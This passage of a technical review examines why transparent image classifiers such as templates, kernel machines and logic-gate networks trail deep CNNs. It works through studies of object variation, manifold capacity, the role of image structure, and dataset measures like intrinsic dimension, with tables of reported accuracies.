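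The near-perfect accuracy on plain backgrounds before variation is added is partly due to memorisation. Each category had about 16 computer models and 600 images per level, so without variation many test images must have been near-copies of training images. In the five-class version by Ghodrati and colleagues, which used half as many training images, raw-pixel accuracy dropped sharply at the first step of variation. The smaller training set may be the reason, because fewer images cover less of the variation.

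Some of the gap may also come from training data, since the deep networks had learned their features from many other images. But more examples of the same objects barely helped the V1-like model in the 2008 test, so data alone probably cannot fix a rule that has no way to handle shifts and turns.

These tests provide much less evidence about variation among different objects in the same category, because they used only between five and about 16 objects per category, and the same objects generally appeared in both training and test images. A test of this variation would hold position and pose fixed and use new objects in the test images.

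### Comparisons with the visual cortex

Some of the same researchers recorded brain activity in macaque monkeys looking at the pictures. They measured V4, an intermediate visual area, and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a later area important for recognising objects. Yamins and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the recordings. With little variation, the classifiers for both areas were about as accurate as people. With more variation, the accuracy of the V4 classifiers dropped quickly, while that of the IT classifiers stayed close to human accuracy.

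*The Neural Representation Benchmark and its Evaluation on Brain and Machine* (Cadieu, Hong and colleagues, 2013) gives exact scores for a seven-category version. Its measure finds the main directions in which a model's outputs differ between images, then predicts the categories from the first few directions, then from more and more. The score is the average quality of these fits, not an accuracy. Outputs unrelated to the categories should score about 0.5, because any given share of the directions would fit roughly that share of the labels by chance.

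| Outputs | Low variation | Medium variation | High variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1-like model | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Recordings from V4 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Recordings from IT | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| AlexNet | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The table has no row for raw pixels, but the V1-like model, with its fixed filters, is the nearest equivalent. AlexNet's lead over it grows from 0.04 at low variation to 0.28 at medium variation. The lead then narrows to 0.23, because the V1-like model's score is already close to 0.5 and can't fall much further.

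A follow-up by Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014), *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, tested only images with high variation, but measured how well the results carried over to new images. The V1-like model stayed near chance however complex the decision boundary was. A CNN from 2013 matched the IT recordings after corrections for noise and the number of recording sites.

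### How many objects a linear rule can separate

A mathematical theory explains why variation is so damaging to linear rules. It treats all possible pictures of one object as a set of points, called a manifold, in a space with one dimension per pixel value. A linear rule must put the whole set on one side of its boundary. In *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017) ask how many such sets a linear rule can sort into two randomly chosen groups.

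The capacity α is the largest ratio of the number of objects, P, to the number of inputs, N, at which a suitable rule almost always exists. If each object has only one picture, α is 2 by Cover's result.

Now suppose each object's pictures fill a flat space of D dimensions that extends without limit. The rule must give every picture of an object the same score, so its weights cannot respond to any of those D directions. For P objects this rules out PD directions and leaves N − PD. Within them, each object is again a single point, so P can be at most 2(N − PD), which gives P/N = 2/(1 + 2D). Real manifolds have a limited size and lie between these two cases:

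1/2 ≤ 1/α ≤ 1/2 + D.

For images the size of CIFAR-10's, the limit is about 6,100 single pictures. In the worst case, it falls to 2,048 objects when D is 1, about 560 when D is 5 and about 60 when D is 50.

The size of each set determines where between the limits the capacity falls. *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds*, as *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds* (2015) is titled, studied the simplest case, in which each set is a ball. For a ball with centre c, radius R and label y of +1 or −1, a rule with weights w and no constant succeeds if

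y(w·c) ≥ R‖w_D‖,

where w_D is the part of w that lies along the ball's own D directions. The centre must score well enough for the worst picture in the ball to stay on the right side. A larger radius makes this harder, and more dimensions leave fewer directions in which the weights can avoid the variation.

Chung and colleagues extend this to other shapes. For each set, they find the point that best represents its contact with the separating boundary and track how that point moves as the other sets change. The spread of its positions gives an effective radius and an effective dimension D, and a ball with that radius and dimension has nearly the same capacity as the original set. Capacity falls from high to low as the radius, relative to the set's distance from the origin, rises past a value proportional to 1/√D. With 100 dimensions, even fairly small variation can therefore reduce capacity.

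D can be far larger than the number of ways an object moves. Two numbers describe the position of a single white pixel in a 28 by 28 image, but its 784 possible pictures span a flat space of 783 dimensions. A linear rule also has to treat every blend of an object's pictures as that object. An equal blend of the two horses is (0.5, 0.5), and so is an equal blend of the bench and the table, so no linear boundary can separate the horses from the furniture.

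Having many classes makes a task easier in one respect. With 1,000 equal classes, each template separates one class from 999 others, and such an unequal split allows a much higher capacity for single points. Chung and colleagues found that unequal splits raise the capacity for manifolds only if fR² is much less than 1, where f is the smaller group's share of the objects. When fR² is large, the capacity stays near 1/D however small f is.

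The theory assumes that the sets lie in random directions, their labels are random, and N and P are both very large. The first two assumptions don't hold for photographs, because cars resemble one another and many pictures share the same broad patterns of light. The capacity also determines only whether a perfect rule exists for all possible pictures, not how accurate a rule learned from a few thousand of them will be.

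### The random hierarchy model

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) introduces an artificial task, the random hierarchy model, to study how many examples a classifier needs. Each class can take m forms, each a group of s parts. Each part can also take m forms, each a group of s smaller parts, and so on for L levels, which gives an input with d = sᴸ features. Exchanging one form of a part for another does not change the class, so the forms work like synonyms.

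Producing one input takes 1 + s + … + sᴸ⁻¹ choices, which equals (d − 1)/(s − 1). With n classes, the number of possible inputs is therefore

n × m^((d−1)/(s−1)).

Networks with one hidden layer need training examples in proportion to this total. For deep CNNs whose layers match the hierarchy, the number needed grows roughly as n × mᴸ. The table compares the two quantities for two classes, with s = 2 and m = 3. These quantities show how the requirements grow and are not exact training-set sizes.

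| Levels | Features | Possible inputs | n × mᴸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4,374 | 54 |
| 4 | 16 | about 29 million | 162 |
| 5 | 32 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 486 |

The deep network can learn from far fewer examples because synonyms have the same relationship to the class. Once it has enough data to detect this, it can treat synonyms as one part, then repeat the process at the next level. A learner that cannot group synonyms needs examples of far more of the complete combinations. Nearest neighbour has a related difficulty, since two inputs of the same class may share few features.

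The model comes closer to the second kind of variation than the rendered cars and planes do, because it swaps parts instead of moving a whole object. It assumes that the rules are random, every form of a part is equally likely, and no group of smaller parts can stand for two different parts. It also keeps every part in a fixed place and adds no background. In a photograph, a car can have different wheels and also be further to the left, so the two kinds of variation multiply the number of possible combinations.

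## How much of the gap comes from transparency, and how much from ignoring image structure?

Most of the CIFAR-10 gap comes from treating pixels as an unordered list. When kernel machines and neural networks use image structure equally, the networks lead by only about 5 percentage points, while adding structure raises the accuracy of either by about 27. But these kernel machines are only partly transparent. For models that a person can follow in full, the transparency requirement may lower accuracy as much as ignoring structure does. On ImageNet, there is too little evidence to divide the gap firmly between the two causes.

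### Two properties, four kinds of classifier

Comparing one template per class with a CNN changes two things at once. The CNN is opaque while the template is readable, and the CNN applies the same small filters across the image while the template treats every pixel separately. The table separates these two properties.

| | Pixels as an unordered list | Pixels as a grid with repeated local patterns |
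|---|---|---|
| Opaque | MLPs | CNNs |
| Readable or partly transparent | templates, fully connected kernels, flat logic-gate networks | convolutional kernels, patch dictionaries, convolutional logic-gate networks |

Differences within a row measure the effect of structure, and differences within a column measure the effect of transparency.

A convolution is an MLP layer with most of its freedom removed, as Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, show with a small example. Take an image with two rows of three pixels, x₁ x₂ x₃ and x₄ x₅ x₆, and a 2 by 2 filter with weights f₁ to f₄. The filter fits in two places and gives

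f₁x₁ + f₂x₂ + f₃x₄ + f₄x₅ and
f₁x₂ + f₂x₃ + f₃x₅ + f₄x₆.

An MLP layer with two outputs would have 12 separate weights. The convolution sets four of them to zero and makes the other eight share four values.

An MLP could therefore copy any trained CNN exactly, as Lin, Memisevic and Konda (2015) also note in *How far can we go without convolution*. But the MLP has to learn all those zeros and repeated values from examples. In a CNN's lower layers, each weight is trained on every position in every image, which multiplies its effective number of training examples by several thousand.

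### MLPs from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

Lin and colleagues tested how accurate a network can be on CIFAR-10 without convolution. Their MLP reached 65.7% with narrow linear layers between the wide ones and pretraining without labels. A deeper version that randomly dropped units during training reached 69.6%. Adding shifted, rotated and flipped copies of the training images raised accuracy to 78.6%, about 10 points below a good CNN of the time.

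Adding shifted copies of the training images makes the distinction between the table's two columns less clear. The network still takes its input as an unordered list of pixels, but it can learn from the copies that shifting an image doesn't change its label, and what counts as a shift depends on the image's layout.

Bachmann and colleagues repeated the exercise with modern training and larger datasets. Their improved MLP has skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. They flipped and cropped the training images, blended pairs of them, and trained for up to 5,000 passes through the data. They also pretrained a larger MLP on ImageNet-21k, which has about 12 million images in 11,000 classes.

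| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MLP, unaltered images | 47.1% | 16.5% | 7.3% | 4.7% |
| Improved MLP, altered images | 75.4% | 50.4% | 31.2% | 31.7% |
| Larger MLP, pretrained | 93.6% | 79.2% | 69.9% | 42.5% |
| ResNet-18 (a CNN), altered images | 93.2% | 75.6% | 68.9% | 69.7% |

Without pretraining, ResNet-18 leads the improved MLP by 18 points on CIFAR-10, 25 on CIFAR-100 and 38 on both Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet. In log-odds, the leads are 1.5, 1.1, 1.6 and 1.6. Among opaque networks, ignoring image structure therefore lowers accuracy by many more points on the harder datasets, but the reduction is roughly constant in log-odds.

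Pretraining closes the gap on the first three datasets, though the MLP needed 12 million extra images to match a ResNet-18 trained without them. On ImageNet, the pretrained MLP remains 27 points behind. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that MLPs handle fine distinctions between classes poorly and that smaller images reduced accuracy, since their MLPs used 64 by 64 pixels and ResNet-18 used the original size. Image size can explain only a little of the gap, because a Wide ResNet trained on 64-pixel ImageNet images reached 67.7%.

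### Logic-gate networks against MLPs

Brändle and colleagues compared flat logic-gate networks with MLPs that received the same bits. The next table gives results for the best of their three MLP sizes, and for a flat and a convolutional logic-gate network, each at its best temperature.

| Dataset | MLP | Flat logic-gate network | Convolutional logic-gate network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.4% | 98.3% | 99.0% |
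| Fashion-MNIST | 78.9% | 81.8% | 87.4% |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST | 93.9% | 95.9% | 97.6% |
| EMNIST letters | 87.7% | 88.9% | 92.7% |
| EMNIST balanced | 80.9% | 80.3% | 86.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.9% | 54.7% | 65.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.8% | 22.9% | 31.0% |

The flat network matches or beats the MLP on every dataset except EMNIST's balanced set, where it is half a point behind. Replacing arithmetic with Boolean gates therefore loses almost no accuracy when neither model uses the layout of the image. The comparison somewhat favours the flat network, because choosing its best temperature from test scores inflates its accuracy, and the MLPs had a single training recipe without altered images.

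A network that matches these MLPs is still far less accurate than a CNN. The MLPs score 49.9% on CIFAR-10, about 20 points below the MLP of Lin and colleagues, which also ignored pixel order, and 46 points below a CNN that scores 96%. Coarse inputs are part of the reason. On Fashion-MNIST, the best MLP scored 89.0% on greyscale images but 78.9% on black-and-white ones, a bigger loss than any difference between the MLPs and the flat logic-gate networks in the table.

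Using image structure also makes gate networks more accurate. With the same bits, the convolutional network beats the flat one by 0.7 points on MNIST, 8 on CIFAR-100 and 10.5 on CIFAR-10. Some of this gain may come from size, since the convolutional network has about eight times as many gates on CIFAR-10.

### How local averaging in a kernel tolerates shifts

A fixed-kernel machine can use image structure only through its similarity formula. Shankar, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Kernels Without Tangents*, build such formulas from a few simple operations. For images x and x′ with a single row of pixels, the steps are:

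1. Compare every pixel of one image with every pixel of the other, which gives a table M(i, j) = xᵢx′ⱼ.
2. Replace each entry with M(i−1, j−1) + M(i, j) + M(i+1, j+1). The entry now compares the three-pixel patch around i with the one around j. This corresponds to a convolution.
3. Apply a fixed non-linear function to each entry, so that close matches between patches count for more relative to weak ones.
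4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to compare larger patches.
5. Combine the table into one number, the similarity K(x, x′).

The simplest way to do step 5 is to add up the entries with i = j. A pattern then counts only if it appears in the same place in both images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels*, instead average over small shifts of both images:

K(x, x′) = average of Σᵢ M(i + Δ, i + Δ′), for all Δ and Δ′ from −c to c.

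Suppose each image contains one copy of a pattern, and M is 1 where the two copies meet and 0 elsewhere. With c = 1, there are nine combinations of Δ and Δ′. Three of them line up the copies if they start in the same place, two if they start one pixel apart, and one if they start two pixels apart. The last column averages over every shift of a 32-pixel row, with pixels that leave one end re-entering at the other.

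| Distance between the copies | No averaging | c = 1 | Every shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 1 | 3/9 | 1/32 |
| 1 pixel | 0 | 2/9 | 1/32 |
| 2 pixels | 0 | 1/9 | 1/32 |
| 3 pixels | 0 | 0 | 1/32 |

Only the relative sizes within a column matter, because training rescales the weights. Without averaging, a one-pixel shift destroys the match. With c = 1, the similarity falls gradually as the shift grows, and when the average includes every shift, position has no effect.

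The formula compares whole patches before it averages over shifts, so it measures how many patterns the images share. This order is essential because averaging raw pixels over small shifts would only blur the images, and averaging them over every shift would leave only their total brightness.

Li and colleagues proved that averaging over every shift gives exactly the same predictions as training on every shifted copy of every image. For CIFAR-10, the averaged formula uses only the 50,000 original training images to get the same result as training on 51 million, which is 1,024 copies of each.

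They also measured the effect of the shift limit c, using a kernel with five convolutional layers.

| Largest shift | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6% | 92.3% |
| 4 pixels | 77.1% | 93.8% |
| 12 pixels | 80.1% | 93.6% |
| Whole image | 76.8% | 92.8% |

Tolerating shifts raises accuracy by at most 13.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on Fashion-MNIST, or 0.70 and 0.23 in log-odds. The best limit on the size of the shifts is smaller for Fashion-MNIST, probably because its images are already centred, as Li and colleagues suggest. Going from 5 layers to 14 changed accuracy by about a point at most, so depth matters far less than averaging over shifts. Their best CIFAR-10 result, 88.9%, came from adding mirror images to the training set and using a similar kernel that first compared each image with 2,048 small patches cut from training images.

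### Dividing the CIFAR-10 gap

In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) bring together results that fill nearly every cell of the two-by-two table. They expanded CIFAR-10's training set twentyfold with altered copies of its images, then trained three kernels on the resulting million images. Each kernel corresponds to an infinitely wide network of a certain type. The next table compares the kernels with ordinary networks of the same types, whose scores come from earlier papers.

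| Use of image structure | Kernel machine | Trained network | Network's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully connected) | 64.1% | 69.4% | 5.3 points |
| Local patterns, compared in the same place | 81.3% | 85.6% | 4.3 points |
| Local patterns, averaged over places | 91.2% | 96.0% | 4.8 points |

Accuracy rises by 31.9 points from the fully connected kernel to the best CNN. Adding image structure to the kernel accounts for 27.1 points, and then replacing the structured kernel with a network accounts for the other 4.8. In the opposite order, switching to a network adds 5.3 points and adding structure adds 26.6. Structure therefore accounts for 83–85% of the gain, depending on the order. Measured in log-odds, its share is 68% if it is added first and 91% if it is added second.

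The result depends on which MLP is used for the opaque, unordered cell. With Lin and colleagues' MLP, which reached 78.6% accuracy, structure would account for 17.4 points of the gap, or 55%. That MLP learned something about image layout from training on shifted and rotated copies of the images, so 55% is probably too low.

Shankar and colleagues made a more closely matched comparison by pairing a kernel with a CNN that had the same layers. With mirror images as the only added data, the CNN led by 3.6 points on CIFAR-10 (93.4% against 89.8%) and by 3.2 on CIFAR-100 (71.4% against 68.2%). On MNIST, both scored 99.5%. A Gaussian kernel, which compares whole images pixel by pixel, scored 98.8% on MNIST but only 57.4% on CIFAR-10, so image structure matters far more for CIFAR-10's photographs than for MNIST's digits.

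The gap also depends on whitening, a preprocessing step that uses statistics from the training images to remove correlations between pixels. A five-layer CNN led its paired kernel by 4 points with whitening and by 10 without it.

More training data does not seem to make up for ignoring image structure. Adlam and colleagues trained the fully connected kernel on 2 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10, and it reached 69.9% accuracy on the real test set. That is 11 points below the convolutional kernel without averaging, which had only altered copies of the original images.

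On harder images, the kernel also trails the CNN by more percentage points, but the difference in log-odds barely changes. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of 2,000 more difficult test images, the best kernel scored 79.4% and the CNN 89.8%. That gap is 10.4 points, compared with 4.8 on CIFAR-10, while the log-odds difference is 0.83, compared with 0.84.

These kernels are all only partly transparent. Rohlfs's linear classifier, which amounts to one template per class, scored 41.0% on CIFAR-10, 28 points below the 69.4% network, which is itself 27 points below the CNN. If only readable models count as transparent, transparency and missing image structure each account for about half of the 55-point gap. The split might differ if image structure were added first, but testing that would require a readable model that uses local patterns, and none of the studies covered here includes one.

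### Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet

On Tiny-ImageNet, the best kernel of Adlam and colleagues reached 44.7%, more than three times the convolutional logic-gate network's 13.35%. The gap on that dataset can therefore be at most 55 points, down from 87. Adlam and colleagues compare their kernel with two published networks trained without altered images, a ResNet-18 that scored 43.1% and the newer ConvMixer-16, which scored 45.4%. The improved MLP of Bachmann and colleagues, also trained without altered images, scored 8.9%. These results suggest that, under this restriction, using image structure adds over 30 points on Tiny-ImageNet, while replacing the kernel with an opaque network adds almost nothing.

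When trained on altered images, the ResNet-18 of Bachmann and colleagues scored 68.9%, 24 points above the kernel. A network can train on a fresh alteration at every pass with almost no extra computation, but a kernel machine has to store each altered copy as another training image and compare it with all the others. Shankar and colleagues estimate that 100 copies of each image would make the table of similarities 10,000 times larger, and that fitting the weights could take a million times longer. Much of the 24-point gap may therefore reflect limits on computation and could shrink with more efficient methods.

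Computing time has also kept the best kernels off ImageNet. Adlam and colleagues put the time to compute the similarities for CIFAR-10 at about 300 hours on one graphics card, compared with under a minute for a Gaussian kernel. The time grows with the square of the number of images, so ImageNet-32 would take well over 100,000 hours. It also grows with the square of the number of pixels, because the formula compares every position with every other. Comparing two images at 224 by 224 pixels would take 2,401 times as long as at 32 by 32.

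Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a convolutional kernel on all of ImageNet-32, but they had to leave out averaging over positions, which adds 10 to 14 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. They report an accuracy gap between this kernel and a CNN with the same layers. When they trained the CNN only to the kernel's accuracy on ImageNet-32, it did worse than the kernel after transfer to other datasets.

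*Convolutional Deep Kernel Machines* (2023) describes a newer layered kernel method that reached 92.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 72% on CIFAR-100. It has no ImageNet result either, because the method still needed too much memory and computation for such a large dataset.

A rough estimate for ImageNet has to use MLPs as the intermediate point instead. The best flat logic-gate network scored 6.15% on ImageNet-32, the best MLP without pretraining scored 31.7% at 64 pixels, and the Wide ResNet scored 67.7% at 64 pixels. By these figures, about 26 points of the 62-point gap would come from transparency and 36 from ignoring image structure.

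The 26 points probably overestimate how much of the gap comes from transparency. Without altered images, the MLPs of Bachmann and colleagues scored only 4.7% and 8.7% on ImageNet, about the same as the logic-gate network. Most of the MLP's lead therefore came from altered images and long training, which nobody appears to have tried with the gates at this scale. Ignoring image structure probably explains more than half of the ImageNet gap, as it does on CIFAR-10, but no test of a kernel with averaging has confirmed this yet.

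### Does structure make a model unreadable?

One objection to this comparison is that the structured models gain accuracy by giving up the transparency that made them worth considering. The Gaussian kernel computes similarity from a single distance between two images, while the best convolutional kernel starts from about a million pairs of positions for every pair of CIFAR-10 images and passes them through ten layers. With a million training images, a full explanation of one label would be a weighted sum of a million such similarities. A person can look at the training images that contributed most, but can't easily say why the formula treats them as similar to the one being classified.

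This objection is a good reason not to call the kernels readable. It weakens the comparison between kernels less, because the kernels that use image structure have the same number of weights as those that ignore it and differ only in the similarity formula.

A classifier can use image structure without having many layers. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods*, Thiry, Belilovsky and colleagues (2021) cut 10,000 random patches of 6 by 6 pixels from CIFAR-10's training images and whitened them. For every patch of a new image, their model marks the 40% of stored patches closest to it. It then counts the marks in each region of the image and passes the counts to a linear classifier. This model reached 85.6% accuracy, and a version with 60,000 patches and a softer form of marking reached 86.9%. Accuracy fell to 78.6% when they replaced the stored patches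 with random noise, so it depends partly on taking the patches from real images.

This model is easier to inspect than a ten-layer kernel because anyone can look at the stored patches. But it is only partly transparent, since it matches each patch of a new image to 4,000 of the 10,000 stored patches and has over a million weights. The method also runs on full ImageNet, where Thiry and colleagues report that it beats all earlier methods without learned features, including CNNs with random filters, which classify about 20% of images correctly.

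Using image structure can also make individual parts of a model easier to understand. Each tree in a convolutional logic-gate network takes input from only a small window, so one can draw the local pattern that switches it on. The whole network is still hard to understand because it has many trees and further layers above them.

### Decision trees and complexity

Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, makes a more theoretical argument that accuracy and simplicity can conflict even for rules as plain as decision trees. The paper measures a function's complexity by the total size of the weights that a network with one very wide hidden layer would need to reproduce it. For a function of one variable, this is roughly how much its slope changes in total.

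The rule "yes if the pixel's brightness is between 0.4 and 0.6" gives a score of 1 inside the interval and 0 outside. If the score instead rises from 0 to 1 over a distance w, stays at 1 across the interval and falls back to 0 over the same distance, its slope changes by 1/w four times, so the complexity is 4/w. That is 40 for w = 0.1 and 400 for w = 0.01. A perfectly sharp rule has w = 0 and infinite complexity.

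Kumar proves that the sharp score of a decision tree has infinite complexity for any number of inputs. With two or more inputs, softening each question separately generally leaves the complexity infinite, whether with a straight ramp as above or an S-shaped curve. Blurring the whole tree with a Gaussian makes the complexity finite, but the upper bound on it grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. The actual complexity may be lower than this bound.

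We can also infer little about classification accuracy from this result, because a classifier needs only the right label, not a score close to 0 or 1. In the example, a gentle slope with w = 0.4 has a complexity of only 10, but it reproduces the rule exactly if we answer "yes" when the score reaches 1. Kumar proves that a smooth score of finite complexity can do the same for a box with any number of sides.

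The argument also concerns how hard it is for a shallow network to imitate a tree, whereas the accuracy gap on photographs depends on how large a tree would have to be to imitate a deep network. The experiments used artificial boxes, in one case with ten inputs, rather than images.

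## Which dataset properties best predict the size of the gap?

No single property predicts the accuracy gap on all the benchmarks. The number of classes best matches the gap's growth from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, but MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 all have ten classes and very different gaps. Intrinsic dimension separates MNIST from the photographic datasets but ranks CIFAR-100 below CIFAR-10. Most published measures were designed to predict a deep network's accuracy rather than its lead over a transparent classifier.

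### Difficulty is not the gap

A good predictor should be computable before anyone trains the classifiers, and it should rank datasets by the size of the gap rather than by how hard they are for every model. Suppose a deep network scores 95% and a transparent classifier 90% on one dataset, and 60% and 55% on another. The second dataset is much harder, but the gap is 5 points on both. A measure that tracks only difficulty would wrongly predict a wider gap on the second.

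### Intrinsic dimension

A dataset's intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which its images vary. For the single moving white pixel described earlier, it is two, one for each coordinate.

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated it from the distances between neighbouring images. In a set with d dimensions, the number of images within a distance r of a given image grows roughly as rᵈ. Doubling the distance takes in twice as many images if d is 1 and 1,024 times as many if d is 10. With many dimensions, an image's nearest neighbours are therefore all almost equally far away. If Tⱼ is the distance to the jth nearest neighbour, the estimate at one image is

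d = 1 / (average of ln(Tₖ/Tⱼ) for j from 1 to k − 1).

If an image's three nearest neighbours are at distances 4, 5 and 6, the estimate is 3.4. If they are at 5.8, 5.9 and 6, it is 39. The method doesn't use the labels, and for a whole dataset it averages the logarithms over all images before taking the reciprocal.

| Neighbours used (k) | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
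| 3 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 26 |
| 5 | 11 | 14 | 18 | 21 | 38 |
| 10 | 12 | 18 | 22 | 25 | 43 |
| 20 | 13 | 19 | 23 | 26 | 43 |

All these numbers are much smaller than the pixel counts, and the order of the datasets is the same in every row. But that order depends on the estimator. A method that uses only the two nearest neighbours gives 15 for MNIST, 11 for CIFAR-10, 9 for CIFAR-100 and 7 for SVHN, which would make MNIST the most complex of the four.

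Pope and colleagues chose their estimator after testing it on pictures from BigGAN, a network that turns 128 numbers into a picture of a chosen ImageNet class. Fixing all but ten of those numbers limits the pictures to ten dimensions, and the estimates for pictures of basenji dogs were close to ten. For higher dimensions, the estimates were much too low. With 10,000 pictures, they were between 20 and 32 whether 64 or 128 numbers could vary, so ImageNet's true dimension may be well above 43.

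The researchers used the same generator to separate the effect of intrinsic dimension from that of pixel count. They trained ResNet-18 to tell basenjis from beagles in 32 by 32 pixel images, varying 16, 32, 64 or all 128 of the generator's input numbers. The network needed more training images to reach a given accuracy when more of these numbers varied. With all 128 varying, resizing the images to widths from 16 to 256 pixels made little or no difference to how many the network needed.

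Two further tests changed real images. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 raised its estimated dimension (with k = 3) from 13 to about 20 with 256 noise dimensions and to 136 with 2,560, and the number of training images needed mostly rose with it. The other test applied up to four kinds of change (scaling, shifting, rotating and shearing) to printed letters. The estimated dimension rose from 1.8 to 6.1, and the network again generally needed more examples. Noise is a form of clutter, and shifts and rotations are a form of variation within a class, so intrinsic dimension partly summarises clutter and within-class variation rather than being a separate explanation.

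On unaltered datasets the relationship was looser. Pope and colleagues compared pairs of classes from MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, all at 32 by 32 pixels. The number of examples needed broadly followed intrinsic dimension, but some of the curves crossed when there were few training images, and SVHN and CIFAR-10 were closer together than their dimensions suggested. They concluded that intrinsic dimension is not the only property that matters. All of these tests used ResNet-18, so they show what makes images hard for a deep network but not whether a transparent classifier would be affected more.

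### Medical images break the pattern

Konz, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *The Intrinsic Manifolds of Radiological Images and their Role in Deep Learning*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of seven sets of X-rays, MRI scans and CT scans. They trained ResNet-18 on 2,000 images from each set to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a haemorrhage. Accuracy fell by about 1.9 percentage points for each extra dimension. For ordinary pictures it fell by 0.75 points, based on only four datasets.

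The medical images generally had a lower intrinsic dimension but were harder to classify. A set of knee X-rays with an intrinsic dimension of 13 was harder than ImageNet, which has 43. Ranking datasets from different fields by intrinsic dimension therefore puts them in the wrong order of difficulty.

The classification task also matters. Konz and colleagues changed which diagnosis the model had to detect in three of the datasets, for example from fluid around the lungs to fluid inside them. In a fit across all seven datasets, ResNet-18's accuracy loss per intrinsic dimension then fell from 2.0 points to 1.2. Intrinsic dimension can't account for this change because it doesn't depend on the labels.

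Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, propose label sharpness, a measure that uses the labels. For two classes, it is 1 divided by the smallest distance between two images with different labels, in a sample of 1,000. It is high if a small change in the image can change the label, as when a small tumour appears in a breast scan. The medical datasets typically scored about 2.5 times as high as the ordinary ones. Konz and Mazurowski suggest this partly explains why error rises faster with intrinsic dimension on medical images. Sharp labels would probably hurt nearest neighbour badly, since the closest stored image could easily have the wrong label, but their experiments used only CNNs.

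### How fast kernel machines learn

Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019), in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, studied transparent classifiers. They trained Gaussian and Laplace kernel machines to tell odd digits from even ones on MNIST, and one group of five classes from the other five on CIFAR-10. With n training images, the error fell roughly as n^(−β), where β was about 0.4 on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10 for both kernels.

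Halving the error requires m times as many images, where m^(−β) = 1/2, so m = 2^(1/β). The table applies this formula to the measured exponents and to two predictions.

| Source of the exponent | MNIST exponent | MNIST data to halve the error | CIFAR-10 exponent | CIFAR-10 data to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 0.4 | 5.7 times | 0.1 | 1,024 times |
| Predicted from the kernel and labels | 0.36 | 6.9 times | 0.07 | about 20,000 times |
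| 1 / effective dimension | 0.067 | about 33,000 times | 0.029 | about 34 billion times |

A training set 1,024 times the size of CIFAR-10's would contain 51 million photographs. Lowering the exponent from 0.1 to 0.07, as in the second row, makes this figure 20 times as large.

To get the second row, Spigler and colleagues split the labels into patterns, ordered from easiest to hardest for the kernel to learn. With n images, a kernel machine can learn roughly the first n patterns, and the rest become error. On CIFAR-10, more of the labels depend on the harder patterns. This calculation needs the labels and a large table of similarities, but it doesn't require fitting a classifier at every training-set size.

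The last row uses only the effective dimension, 15 for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10, measured from how quickly nearest neighbours get closer as images are added. It gives the worst case for a rule whose score cannot jump suddenly. Real datasets are much easier because their labels vary more smoothly than this worst case assumes. In the theory, β = 2s/d, where d is the effective dimension and s measures smoothness, so s is about 3 for MNIST and 1.75 for CIFAR-10. If CIFAR-10's labels were as smooth as MNIST's, its exponent would be 0.17. By this rough calculation, the higher dimension explains most of the slowdown.

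Learning exponents can also predict how the gap changes with more data. Spigler and colleagues quote exponents of 0.3 to 0.5 for deep networks on ImageNet. Suppose a deep network has an exponent of 0.3 and an error of 10%, while a kernel machine has an exponent of 0.1 and an error of 40%. Ten times as much data would lower the errors to about 5% and 32%. The gap would shrink from 30 points to 27, but the error ratio would rise from 4 to 6.3.

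Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, avoid the table of similarities altogether. They start from the dataset's covariance, which gives its main directions of variation and the variance along each. For a pattern that multiplies several directions together, they approximate how easily the kernel learns it as

c × (the product of the variances of those directions),

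where c depends on the kernel and on how many directions the pattern multiplies. Take two directions with variances 0.5 and 0.1. A pattern that uses the first direction twice gets 0.25c, while one that uses the second twice gets 0.01c and needs many more examples. Combined with a breakdown of the labels into such patterns, this predicts a kernel machine's error for any amount of training data. The predictions were accurate on SVHN, ImageNet and CIFAR-5m, a large synthetic set that resembles CIFAR-10.

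For the kernels it covers, this method comes closest to being a good predictor, but it predicts only the kernel's accuracy. It covers kernels that ignore the layout of the image, so shuffling every image's pixels in the same way would not change its predictions. The same shuffling would greatly reduce a CNN's accuracy, as the MNIST-1D experiment showed. Predicting the gap would therefore require a second theory for the CNN.

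### Measures of class overlap

Other measures estimate how much the classes overlap. Branchaud-Charron, Achkar and Jodoin (2019), in *Spectral Metric for Dataset Complexity Assessment*, calculate one in five steps:

1. Reduce each image to a few numbers with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images, followed by t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together on a map.
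2. Take 100 images from each class and estimate how densely the images of every class are packed around them.
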